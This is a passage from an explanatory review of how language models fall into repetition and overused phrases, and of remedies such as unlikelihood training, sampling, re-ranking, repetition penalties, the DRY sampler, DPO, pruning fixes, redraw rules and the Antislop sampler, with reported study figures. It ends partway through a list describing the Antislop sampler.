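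Welleck and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two continuations was more natural. The model with both penalties, using beam search, beat the ordinary model with nucleus (top-p) sampling at p = 0.9 by 47 votes to 33, or 59 percent. It beat the ordinary model with beam search and 4-gram blocking by 50 to 34, or 60 percent. Neither result was significant at the 5 percent level. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 33 would occur about 15 percent of the time.

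They also asked other language-processing researchers to compare texts without knowing which model had written each. The researchers preferred unlikelihood training to nucleus sampling by 30 to 6 and to blocking by 25 to 9, and both differences were significant. The abstract of the 2020 published version, *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, states that the method outperforms both alternatives in human evaluations. Kulikov's 2022 thesis, *Characterizing and Resolving Degeneracies in Neural Autoregressive Text Generation*, includes the published study and gives the same counts. The claim of a significant advantage over the two decoding methods therefore depends on 70 judgments by specialists.

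Unlikelihood training seems to have a smaller advantage when each method is compared with human text. Crowdworkers preferred the human passage over unlikelihood training 64 percent of the time, over blocking 68 percent and over nucleus sampling 69 percent. With 55 to 72 votes in each comparison, these rates are too close to show which method is better.

Crowdworker screening may also have favoured unlikelihood training. To qualify, workers had to choose human text over greedy output in two test questions, and the greedy output visibly looped in at least one of them. The people who passed may have been unusually alert to repetition.

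### Does unlikelihood training dominate?

With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the ordinary model had a seq-rep-4 of 0.015, nearly as low as the 0.013 of the best unlikelihood result. These results therefore don't show that unlikelihood training dominates the decoding methods.

The judges saw only this one sampling setting, which may not have been the best. Its output contained 26,900 different words, compared with 19,800 in human text. Top-k sampling with k = 50, which the judges didn't see, produced 21,900 and had a seq-rep-4 of 0.017, so it was closer to human text on vocabulary and about the same on repetition.

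The best unlikelihood result also needed beam search, which runs the model on ten partial texts at every step, while sampling and greedy decoding run it on one. With greedy decoding, the model trained with both penalties had a seq-rep-4 of 0.058, so nucleus sampling produced less repetition with roughly the same amount of computation during generation.

Combining unlikelihood training with nucleus sampling reduces repetition too far, to below the human level. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the unlikelihood model had a seq-rep-4 (the share of repeated 4-grams) of 0.0007, compared with 0.006 for human text, and used 32,400 different words.

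Unlikelihood training produced a model that developers can use with greedy decoding or beam search, which is useful in tasks such as translation, where they usually prefer beam search to sampling. Sampling works well in open-ended writing, so this experiment gives little reason to change the training objective there.

### Word frequencies in dialogue

Dialogue is a better test because it has both a target for word frequency and a rough measure of accuracy. In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) penalised words that a chatbot used more often than people do. They tracked the model's word frequencies during training and weighted each word's penalty by p_model · log(p_model / p_human), so the penalty grew with overuse.

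They divided the vocabulary into four classes, from most frequent to rarest, which account for 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the words people use. The fourth column below shows the share of generated words that would have to move to another class to match those percentages, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences. F1 measures how much a reply's words overlap with the reply a person gave.

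| Method | Frequent words | Rarest words | Share in the wrong class | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.0% | 10.0% | 0% | |
| Maximum likelihood | 49.1% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 0.199 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 0.190 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 0.174 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.3 | 45.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 0.180 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.5 | 42.5% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 0.160 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 41.1% | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.151 |
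| Nucleus, p = 1.0 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues compared unlikelihood at α = 100 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.5, two settings whose F1 scores differ by 0.030. But nucleus sampling at p = 0.5 is closer to human frequencies than unlikelihood at α = 100. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.3 is a better match for that unlikelihood setting, and reduces the F1 difference to 0.010.

The stronger unlikelihood setting, α = 1,000, beats nucleus sampling at p = 0.5 on both F1 and word frequencies, so it extends the frontier between the two measures. But it matches human frequencies only for frequent words, and it raises perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. Sampling at p = 1.0 comes close to human frequencies in all four classes. F1 also somewhat favours unlikelihood, because it compares each reply with a single human reply and so penalises the variety that sampling produces.

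Unlikelihood training and n-gram blocking can work together. People compared whole conversations with an ordinary chatbot and one trained with unlikelihood, both using beam search with 3-gram blocking. They significantly preferred the unlikelihood chatbot, so the training improved the conversations in a way that blocking alone had not.

The loss can also target faults that no rule about repeated words would catch. Li and colleagues used it to train a model against contradictions, with sentence pairs from an existing dataset. The dataset's creators had inferred which pairs were contradictory from crowdworkers' labels of the facts in each sentence. Before this training, the model gave a neutral sentence a higher probability than a contradiction only 18 percent of the time. Afterwards it did so 78 percent of the time. The test measured only these probabilities and did not check replies the model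 had written. Researchers later applied the loss to toxic text.

### Re-ranking with a trained model

A developer can also train a separate model to choose among drafts without changing the generator. *RankGen* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) does this with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that scores how well a continuation fits the preceding text. It was trained to prefer the real continuation over passages from elsewhere in the same document and over continuations written by a language model, which often contained repetition or invented facts.

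"RankGen: Improving Text Generation with Large Ranking Models" tests a model, RankGen, that scores how well a continuation fits the text before it. The basic method draws 20 continuations by nucleus sampling and keeps the one with the best score. The paper measures quality mainly with MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text (higher is better). Averaged over four generators and two kinds of text, nucleus sampling alone scored 77.3. Choosing the continuation with the lowest perplexity reduced this to 65.2, while choosing with RankGen raised it to 83.4. Using RankGen repeatedly during generation raised it to 85.0. English teachers and writers preferred RankGen's output to that of nucleus sampling 74.5 percent of the time.

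Ranking drafts by perplexity has the same likelihood trap as greedy decoding. A language model's own probabilities are also a poor test of whether text resembles human writing. GPT-2 XL gave the human continuation a higher probability than a generated one only 26.5 percent of the time, whereas RankGen scored the human one higher 83.7 percent of the time. Re-ranking can improve text without retraining the generator, but only with a suitable score, and here it required 20 drafts for each output.

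Changing the generator's training sometimes had a larger effect than re-ranking its output. On excerpts from books, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on web text scored 69.7 with nucleus sampling, and re-ranking with the best version of RankGen raised this to 80.7. A model of the same size fine-tuned on books scored 92.6 without re-ranking, and RankGen added at most 2.4 points. The gain from fine-tuning on books came from more suitable training data, with the ordinary training objective unchanged.

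### Repetition in the training data

Researchers have also disagreed about what causes repetition in generated text. Holtzman and colleagues blamed decoding methods that look for the most probable text, whereas Welleck and colleagues blamed the likelihood objective. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue that repetition in the training data is the more basic cause.

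Researchers sorted the passages in each of five text collections by how often each passage repeated a 2-gram, split each collection into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output, and the output was over ten times as repetitive as the training text.

To test the cause more directly, they introduced *repetition dropout*, which randomly hides repeated n-grams from the model's attention mechanism (the part that lets it use earlier words) during training. The model is still trained to predict every word with the ordinary loss, but it is less able to rely on copying.

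On Wikitext-103, repetition dropout reduced the share of repeated 4-grams in greedy output from 32.6 to 2.1 percent. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 22.7 percent, and token-level unlikelihood to 22.9 percent. But repetition dropout raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, while token-level unlikelihood left it almost unchanged. The comparison also omitted the stronger sequence-level version of unlikelihood. In the experiment by Welleck and colleagues, which used a different model, the token-level and sequence-level penalties together removed 87 percent of greedy repetition and raised perplexity by 1.1 points. Repetition dropout removed 93 percent and raised perplexity by 6.3 points.

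Perplexity may have risen because removing copying makes a model worse at predicting real text. When the researchers hid earlier mentions of words related to a text's topic, the model's probability for the next mention fell noticeably.

They also argue that earlier remedies worked because they penalised repetition in the data. One remedy, ScaleGrad, discourages all words that have already appeared, and it reduced repeated 4-grams to 4.4 percent. Discouraging only the words that were actually repeated gave 6.9 percent, and discouraging a random set of the same size gave 10.9 percent. The random set still achieved about three quarters of the original reduction, so most of the effect did not depend on targeting repetition.

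Repetition in the training data doesn't fully explain repetition in the output. Human text on Wikitext-103 repeated only 0.3 percent of its 4-grams, about a hundredth of the rate in greedy output. Decoding clearly helps amplify the repetition, because sampling removes most of it without changing the data or the objective. Most likely, models learn to copy because copying helps prediction, and greedy decoding then turns a slight preference for repetition into a loop.

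In the OPT family of models, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests and responses, helped when the data contained little repetition. With greedy decoding, Llama 2 7B repeated 38.5 percent of its 4-grams before tuning and 8.9 percent after tuning on the Alpaca instruction dataset. After tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which was nearly twice as repetitive as Alpaca, it still repeated 36.8 percent. The two datasets also differed in content, so repetition in the data may not explain the whole gap.

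By 2023, loops were "relatively rare" in some instruction-tuned models such as ChatGPT, according to *Repetition In Repetition Out*, though the paper gives no rate for ChatGPT. They later returned in reasoning models, which write much longer outputs.

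## Repetition loops in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Some repetition in that text is useful, such as when the model restates facts, checks results or returns to earlier steps. But the model can also repeat one passage until it reaches the token limit. The user then pays for thousands of tokens and often gets no answer.

### How often reasoning models loop

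Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *WAIT, WAIT, WAIT... WHY DO REASONING MODELS LOOP?*, tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. These are the rates under greedy decoding:

| Model | Responses that looped |
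|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

If the definition of a loop were less strict and required only ten appearances of a ten-token run, the rate for OpenThinker3-1.5B would be 84 percent. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the looser definition flagged and found that the repetition in nearly all of them was harmless, such as a calculation reusing one expression.

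The last three rows are the most informative. The OpenThinker3 models come from distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) trains on text written by a larger one (the teacher), here QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often, but the smaller student looped in 30 percent of responses and the teacher in 4 percent. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the extra loops come from errors in learning.

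Harder problems also produced more loops in most of the models. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent to the easiest. The two Phi-4 models were exceptions, because they often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had some additional reinforcement learning, which made almost no difference to its loop rate.

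### Why an easy step beats the right one

Errors in learning don't have to favour loops, so Pipis and colleagues looked for a reason they do. Suppose that at a certain kind of step, the teacher restates a known fact with probability 0.3 and takes the one action that makes progress with probability 0.7. Which action makes progress varies from case to case, with each of five actions being right equally often. The student has learned when to restate a fact but hasn't learned which of the five actions fits each case.

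Maximum-likelihood training then leads the student to match the teacher's average probabilities over all cases. The student assigns a probability of 0.3 to restating the fact and 0.7/5 = 0.14 to each of the five actions. Restating the fact is therefore its most probable choice, even though the teacher's most probable choice makes progress. Under greedy decoding, the student restates the fact, reaches nearly the same step and restates it again.

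If the easy action has probability p and the model can't distinguish the right action from n − 1 others, each of those n candidates gets probability (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, the easy action becomes the most probable once n reaches three.

Raising the temperature helps only up to a point in this example. The student restates the fact 81 percent of the time at T = 0.25, 48 percent at T = 0.5 and 30 percent at T = 1. Even at T = 1, the right action has a probability of only 0.14. If every other choice leads back to the same step, the student needs seven attempts on average, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. Higher temperatures can't close that gap, because they move the probability of each of the six options towards one in six.

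Pipis and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch to find a path through a graph. Five paths led out from a central node, and one reached the goal. The training walks took the right path with probability 0.5, took a wrong one with probability 0.2, and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the trained model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the central node. At a temperature of 1 it escaped these loops, but its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal within the token limit 72 percent of the time, while a perfect learner would almost always have reached it.

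The real models showed the same pattern. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. On one problem, Pipis and colleagues cut off the smaller student's text just before a loop and had each model continue it 50 times at T = 0.7. GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained a useful insight. This example illustrates the explanation but doesn't establish how often it applies.

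When the learning errors are small, raising the temperature can be enough to prevent loops. In another version of the graph task, the training walks chose among the five paths at random and started over after a wrong choice. The model learned nearly equal probabilities for the paths, but the path with a slightly higher probability on one visit to the central node usually had the highest probability on the next visit too. Greedy decoding therefore kept retrying the same paths and reached the goal only 44 percent of the time. Sampling at any of the tested temperatures above zero raised this to about 99 percent, and at T = 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

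A change to the training data also solved this version of the task. When Pipis and colleagues lowered the probability of each already-visited path by 0.1 in the training walks, the model reached the goal every time under greedy decoding. For small errors, sampling and retraining therefore worked about equally well, but sampling took far less compute.

### When a loop locks

Once a loop has started, the tokens that would continue it are known in advance. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can therefore multiply the probabilities of those tokens to calculate how likely the loop is to continue. Chen and Wang (2026) used this in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* to work out when a loop cannot end.

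With top-p sampling at 0.9, a token that has a probability of 0.9 or more meets the threshold alone, so the sampler drops all other tokens and always chooses it. When that token continues the loop, Chen and Wang call the position locked. If every position in the repeated passage stays locked, the loop continues until the token limit.

Min-p at 0.1 locks a position when the loop token is more than ten times as likely as its strongest rival, and greedy decoding locks it whenever the loop token is the most probable. Plain sampling never locks. Lowering the temperature before applying top-p makes locking easier. At T = 0.7, a loop-token probability of only 0.823 is enough to guarantee it.

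Models reach these thresholds because each repetition makes further repetition more likely. Chen and Wang gave eleven models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) passages repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the odds in favour of the typical loop token ranged from about 400 to 1 in one model to about 66 million to 1 in another. With top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the passages were still locked over the last ten repetitions, depending on the model.

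A loop can waste a whole response without locking. If a 20-token passage continues with probability 0.999 at every token, it has a 37 percent chance of repeating another 50 times. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B for 360 pieces of structured text each, such as tables, lists and JSON (a standard data format). With the recommended settings, 59 of Qwen's outputs and 54 of Llama's looped until they reached the length limit. Removing truncation while keeping the temperature at 0.6 made locking impossible, but 53 and 40 outputs still looped to the limit.

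Plain sampling at T = 1 reduced these numbers to 24 and zero, but again did not make the model good at the task. For Llama, it also lowered the average share of requested items in the output from 66 to 47 percent.

### Penalties with a ceiling

Many programs offer penalties that make a model less likely to reuse tokens. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score of every token that has already appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token appears. A repetition penalty divides a repeated token's score by a constant if the score is positive and multiplies it by the same constant if the score is negative.

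A fixed penalty can fail to break a locked loop. A loop token is certain to lock once its probability reaches 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Subtracting 2 from the token's score divides its odds by e², or about 7.4, so its odds before the penalty must reach 66.5 to 1, a probability of 0.985, for it to be certain to lock. Many loop tokens pass that level after enough repetitions, so the penalty often only delays the lock. In ten of the eleven models, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77 percent of the test passages locked.

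A frequency penalty that counts tokens across the whole text keeps growing as a loop repeats, and it left no passages locked in repetition. Many programs count only the most recent tokens, which caps the penalty. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, counts the last 64 by default. Across the same ten models, a frequency penalty of 0.5 with that window left 56 to 99 percent of passages locked.

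Another flaw of the repetition penalty is that its effect depends on the arbitrary zero point of the token scores. Adding the same number to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes how much the penalty subtracts. A setting of 1.1 lowers a score of 10 by 0.9 and a score of 20 by 1.8, even if both scores represent the same probability.

Penalties on single tokens can also damage code and structured text, which must repeat the same brackets, keywords and field names, but the damage depends on the kind of penalty and its strength. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, the share of JSON outputs that a program could read fell from 27 to 16 percent for Qwen and from 13 to 4 percent for Llama. These shares rest on only 45 outputs per model. A mild repetition penalty of 1.1 over the same window raised the shares to 51 and 36 percent, although 26 of the 720 structured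 outputs still looped until the limit.

### The DRY sampler

In 2024 Philipp Weidmann proposed a sampler called DRY, short for "don't repeat yourself", which penalises reuse only when it continues a repeated sequence. At each step, DRY looks for earlier passages that match the most recent tokens. If a candidate token would extend a match of n tokens, and n is at least a minimum length a, DRY subtracts λ · b^(n − a) from the token's score.

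With the default settings of λ = 0.8, b = 1.75 and a = 2, the penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 13.1 for seven. A penalty of 13.1 divides the candidate's odds by about 500,000. DRY protects formatting by not letting a match cross a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. It never penalises these tokens, which are called sequence breakers.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested DRY on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the share of steps in which a new token extended a run of at least four tokens that had appeared before. DRY reduced this share from 12.4 to 6.5 percent, while the best ordinary penalty reduced it to 8.3 percent. Random changes to the token scores, made as often as DRY's, had almost no effect, so DRY's reduction comes from matching earlier text.

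That measure counts the same event that DRY penalises, so a fall is unsurprising. The human study is more informative. Across 600 pairs of outputs, raters judged DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops 48 percent of the time and worse 7 percent of the time. They saw no clear difference in fluency or formatting. Against a repetition penalty of 1.15, they preferred DRY's formatting 64 percent of the time and the repetition penalty's 8 percent of the time. Some wrote that the repetition penalty had broken bulleted lists.

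N-gram blocking reduced the repeated runs further, to 4.3 percent of steps. But on Llama-3-70B it lowered accuracy by more than ten points on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. DRY left both scores almost unchanged.

### The blind spot and a penalty that counts

Sequence breakers also cap DRY's penalty. If the repeated passage never has more than six tokens between breakers, a match can't be longer than five tokens and the penalty never exceeds 4.3. Top-p at 0.9 is then certain to keep only the loop token once that token's probability before the penalty reaches about 0.998. Short lines, quoted dialogue and JSON records contain many breakers, and loops are also most common in structured text.

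Chen and Wang confirmed this by inserting a colon at regular intervals into ordinary sentences. Of the passages that locked under top-p alone, 61 percent stayed locked with DRY when the colons were six tokens apart, but only 0.2 percent did when they were eight tokens apart. With semicolons, which are not breakers, none stayed locked. In ordinary use of six models, DRY reduced loops from 448 to 199, and none of the remaining loops had more than seven tokens between breakers.

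Removing the breakers eliminated the loops, but it also reduced the share of readable JSON outputs from 31 to 18 percent for Qwen and from 27 to 11 percent for Llama. Chen and Wang instead proposed a *count term*, which ignores breakers and counts how many times the candidate token has already followed the last 24 tokens. When this count, c, is at least 2, the program subtracts 0.8 · 3^(c − 2) from the candidate's score.

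This penalty is 0.8 for a count of two, 7.2 for four and 64.8 for six. The strongest lock in their measurements could withstand a penalty of 37.6, so six earlier occurrences were always enough to open a lock. A program can add the count term to DRY or use it in place of DRY's penalty on match length. The table compares both options with DRY alone and with each model's usual settings. The loop counts come from 1,800 structured outputs by five models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems. The last column combines results for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks where the user asks for exact copies of a text.

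| Sampler | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | Copying tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 50.2% | 77% |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 38.8% | 14% |
| DRY with count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 39.4% | 9% |
| Count term only | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 49.2% | 43% |

DRY alone reduced accuracy on MATH-500 by 14.2 points for Qwen and 11.4 points for Llama. On the easier GSM8K, the losses were 2.5 and 5.1 points. Mathematical derivations often repeat expressions, and DRY starts to penalise a repeat after only a few tokens. In one response, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its final answer. Qwen ran out of tokens on many of the other problems it lost.

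Weidmann and colleagues, by contrast, reported an unchanged GSM8K score, but their model had 70 billion parameters and they used DRY with a window of 1,024 tokens, whereas Chen and Wang used much smaller models and a window of 4,096. With the shorter window, Qwen recovered 5 of the 14 points it had lost on MATH-500, and Llama recovered less than one. Model size and problem difficulty probably explain most of the remaining difference between the two studies.

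The count term alone is the best of these options for mathematics, because it keeps the accuracy of the usual settings and removes almost every loop that would have reached the limit. However, it makes the model worse than the usual settings do at copying text on request. DRY has one advantage over the count term, which is that it pushes models towards new items. On four of the five models, outputs under DRY contained 4 to 7 percentage points more of the requested items.

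### Beam search, a penalty and DPO in production

All of these samplers leave the model's learning errors in place. Training can in principle correct them. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) compared the two approaches on a real system. Their company, Shenzhen Sunline Tech, used a language model to explain the code of banking transactions. With greedy decoding, about three quarters of its batch runs got stuck in loops, and a job that normally took 28 minutes could take up to 160.

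The model looped by repeating business rules, listing the same function name over and over, or endlessly adding closing statements to the code for a diagram. Beam search with five partial texts eliminated all three kinds of loop, but only with a setting called early stopping, which ends the search once five texts are complete. None of 20 runs looped with this setting, compared with 6 of 10 without it. Early stopping probably works because a looping text never finishes, so a search that returns the first finished texts excludes it. This wouldn't help in open-ended writing, where beam search can return text that is both finished and repetitive.

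A presence penalty of 1.2 reduced repeated business rules from 9 of 30 cases to none, but didn't stop the other two forms of repetition. Under greedy decoding, this penalty can break a loop only if some unused token is at least 30 percent as likely as the next token in the loop. There may be no such token when the model is listing function names or writing a series of closing statements.

Wang and colleagues also changed the weights with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The preferred responses were correct, and the rejected ones repeated a line 2, 4, 8 or 16 times. The reported loop rates fell from 13–30 percent to zero for business rules, from 60 to 2 percent for function names and from 45 percent to zero for diagrams. Training took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each form.

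The evidence for these numbers is thin. A method that looped 14 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 20 runs without looping. The DPO results rest on 25 to 30 test cases per form, and a rate of 2 percent is impossible with 25 cases, because a single failure would be 4 percent. The time for beam search is 27.8 minutes in one table and 33.2 minutes elsewhere in the paper. Wang and colleagues report no check on whether DPO made the model's other writing worse.

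They did not test ordinary sampling either, because they wanted the same output every time. DPO and beam search probably both worked on this system, but the study therefore can't show that training was necessary. Beam search needed no training, but it used about five times as much memory to store the partial texts.

### Training a pruned model to avoid loops

Pruning is another way to test training, because it damages a model in a known way. Developers remove parts of the model to save memory, then usually fine-tune what remains. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) pruned a Llama model, fine-tuned it on instructions and had it continue Wikipedia text. The share of outputs dominated by one repeated phrase rose from 5.9 percent to between 12 and 15 percent with top-p sampling, and from 27 to about 63 percent with greedy decoding.

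They distinguish the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If R is the chance of entering a loop and ρ is the highest chance of remaining in it for one more token, the chance of a loop lasting ℓ tokens is at most R · ρ^ℓ. Halving R halves this limit, while lowering ρ from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces it about fifteenfold for a 50-token loop. Under top-p sampling, ρ depends on how the retained tokens divide between those that continue the loop and those that leave it. When no retained token leaves the loop, ρ is 1, which is the lock Chen and Wang describe.

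In an experiment on the unpruned model, Lee and colleagues went back to where each loop began, replaced only two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two choices, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs fell from 5.9 to 0.7 percent with sampling and from 26.6 to 10.8 percent with greedy decoding.

The two proposed training objectives follow from this analysis. One of them, FOCUS, modifies distillation, in which the pruned model is trained to match the original model's probabilities. It multiplies each token's term in the KL divergence by q^β + (1 − q)^γ, where q is the original model's probability for the token. When both exponents are above one, tokens with q near 0 or 1 get the most weight. This is meant to keep the pruned model from giving probability to tokens that the original would almost never generate and that could start a loop.

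RePAIR trains on pairs of continuations that begin where a loop started, one that loops and one that does not. Training raises the probability of the non-looping continuation relative to the looping one until they differ by a set margin. This is meant to keep plausible alternatives available at the points where loops begin. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of repeated tokens without indicating which tokens should replace them. Lee and colleagues report that both objectives reduced repetition and improved text quality but slightly raised perplexity.

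The experiments used Llama models on Wikipedia text and instructions, so the results may not carry over to long chains of thought. The replacement experiment also suggests a solution that requires no training. A program can't detect a loop at its first token, but it can do so later, discard the text and try again.

### Redraw first, then train

In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) directly compared redrawing with training. The model was Ornith-1.5-122B, an open reasoning model with 122 billion parameters. Each of its 48 layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and selects eight of them for each token. Jha kept only 64 experts per layer and stored the weights at about two bits each, which reduced the model to an 11.6 GiB file.

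The pruned model looped until it reached the token limit on 44 of 120 programming problems and solved 71. The complete model, stored at the same two-bit precision, solved 107 and had no such loops. The experts that both versions share are byte-for-byte identical, so removing the others must have caused the loops.

Jha tried the simplest remedies first. A presence penalty of 1.5 over a 20,480-token window raised the number of solved problems from 71 to 86. The long window matters because many repeated passages were longer than the usual 64-token window. On 124 other problems with a higher token limit, the same penalty raised the number solved from 74 to 80, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's vendor advises against a presence penalty for precise programming, but a badly pruned model may gain more from fewer loops than it loses in precision.

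An edit to the weights did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 designed a change to four attention heads to suppress loops without training. The change raised the score from 71 to 81 on the problems used to develop it, but lowered the score from 74 to 68 on the 124 other problems.

The next remedy was to stop looping responses and redraw them. A program checks the end of the response as the model writes, and stops it once a passage of up to 6,000 characters has repeated about six times in a row. Very short passages must repeat more times. The program then starts again with a new random seed, up to a total of three draws. On saved responses, this rule caught 72 of 74 that had run to the 32,768-token limit, typically after about 6,000 tokens. It would have wrongly stopped 2 of 360 responses that solved the problem.

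Finally, Jha trained small corrections to the remaining experts and restored two of the removed experts in each layer. Training adjusts the corrections, one layer at a time, to minimise

‖y − f‖² + 0.01 · ‖f − f₀‖²,

averaged over many positions in the training text and divided by the layer's initial error. Here y is the output of the complete model's experts, f is the output of the corrected experts on the same input, and f₀ is the output before correction. The first term makes the pruned model imitate the complete one, and the second discourages large changes. Nothing in this objective refers to loops or repetition. The training removed about 23 percent of the error in a typical layer.

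Jha fixed the methods and the decision rule before testing on 130 new problems. Both versions used the same presence penalty and redraw rule.

| | First draw | Up to three draws |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned model | 89 | 104 |
| Pruned model with trained corrections and restored experts | 100 | 116 |

When both models could redraw, the trained model solved 12 more problems than the untrained one, a gain of 9.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3.1 to 15.4). Training therefore improved results beyond what redrawing achieved alone. But redrawing helped more than training did, since the untrained model with up to three draws solved more problems than the trained model with one.

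If the trained model had been allowed to redraw and the untrained model had not, the trained model would have solved 27 more problems, but redrawing alone could have accounted for 15 of them. To measure what training contributes, researchers therefore have to let the untrained model redraw too. Jha added this baseline only after noticing in earlier tests that running the same model again solved failed problems about as often as the trained corrections did.

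The production study of DPO has no such baseline. If the model there had looped on 60 percent of independent draws, three draws would all have looped in 22 percent of cases, and five draws in 8 percent. Redrawing would have come close to DPO's reported 2 percent only if random sampling looped less often than greedy decoding, which is likely but untested.

In Jha's test, the two remedies mostly fixed different failures. After three draws, the untrained model had 16 finished but wrong answers and 9 responses that still looped, compared with 8 and 4 for the trained version. Redrawing can't help with a finished wrong answer because the program can't detect the error. The drop in wrong answers accounts for 8 of the 12 extra problems solved, but Jha did not test why the trained version gave fewer of them.

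The trained version also took 4.6 hours to run, against 2.7 for the untrained model, so the untrained model could have used more draws in the same time. More draws would not have closed the gap, because 16 of its 26 unsolved problems had finished but wrong answers, which the rule never redraws. Solving the other 10 would have brought its total only to 114.

It is unclear which part of the trained version is responsible for the improvement. In an earlier test on 120 problems, with one sampled answer per problem, the corrections alone raised the number solved from 84 to 88, and the corrections with restored experts raised it to 93. Only the second gain was statistically significant. On two older sets of short programming problems, the trained version solved one more problem out of 164 on the first set and seven fewer out of 378 on the second.

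## Suppressing overused phrases

A stock phrase is harder to notice in a single text than a loop. A reader has no reason to object to one story in which a character's voice is "barely above a whisper", but the phrase becomes a problem when a model uses it in story after story. Critics call such phrases *slop*. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove them both by sampling and by training, using the same model and phrase lists.

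### Measuring overuse

Paech and colleagues had each model write 2,000 stories from Reddit writing prompts. For every word, and every run of two or three words, they calculated the ratio

ρ = (frequency in the model's text) / (frequency in human text).

The human frequencies came from a word-frequency library, Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg's out-of-copyright books. Very common words were removed before phrases were counted, so "heart hammered against his ribs" counts as "heart hammered ribs". In stories by Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, that phrase was 1,192 times as frequent as in human writing, and the name Elara was 85,513 times as frequent. The ratio for Elara is so large partly because the name is rare in human writing. If people write it once in 100 million words, Gemma writes it about once in 1,200 words, or roughly once per story.

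DRY and other repetition penalties depend only on the text so far, so they don't penalize a phrase that occurs once in each of a thousand stories. To suppress such a phrase, someone has to count phrases across many outputs and give the sampler a list of the overused ones. In the 2,000-pattern experiment, the list contained 1,000 single words, 500 two-word phrases and 500 three-word phrases.

Each model needs its own list of phrases to suppress, because the overused phrases differ considerably between model families. Lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) scored models on sixteen kinds of supposed AI marker and found that six, including three of the best known, were no more common in the median model's output than in human text in any domain. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a report that recent models use corrective phrasing such as "X rather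 than Y" more than earlier ones did.

### Why banning tokens damages other words

The simplest way to ban a list of phrases is to give the first token of each phrase a probability of zero. But if a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", banning the first token also removes every other word that begins with that token. With thousands of phrases, the ban removes a large part of the vocabulary.

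Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, measured this damage in English–Czech translation. They banned the content words of a first translation and had the model translate again. Without a ban, the translations scored 0.60 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. A strict ban lowered the score to −0.34 when it blocked every fragment of the words, and to 0.06 when it blocked only completed words. The two versions let through similar shares of banned words, 7 and 9 percent.

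*Don't Say It!* (2026) studies language models playing the word game Taboo. Banning tokens in advance sometimes ruled out suitable words that shared a root with a forbidden word, so the researchers also tried a version that checks each word only once it is complete.

### Going back to where the phrase began

The Antislop sampler also waits for the complete phrase. It works as follows:

1. The program generates text as usual and stores the probabilities of the leading candidates at each position.
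2. After every token or short chunk, it searches the text for listed words, phrases and sentence patterns.
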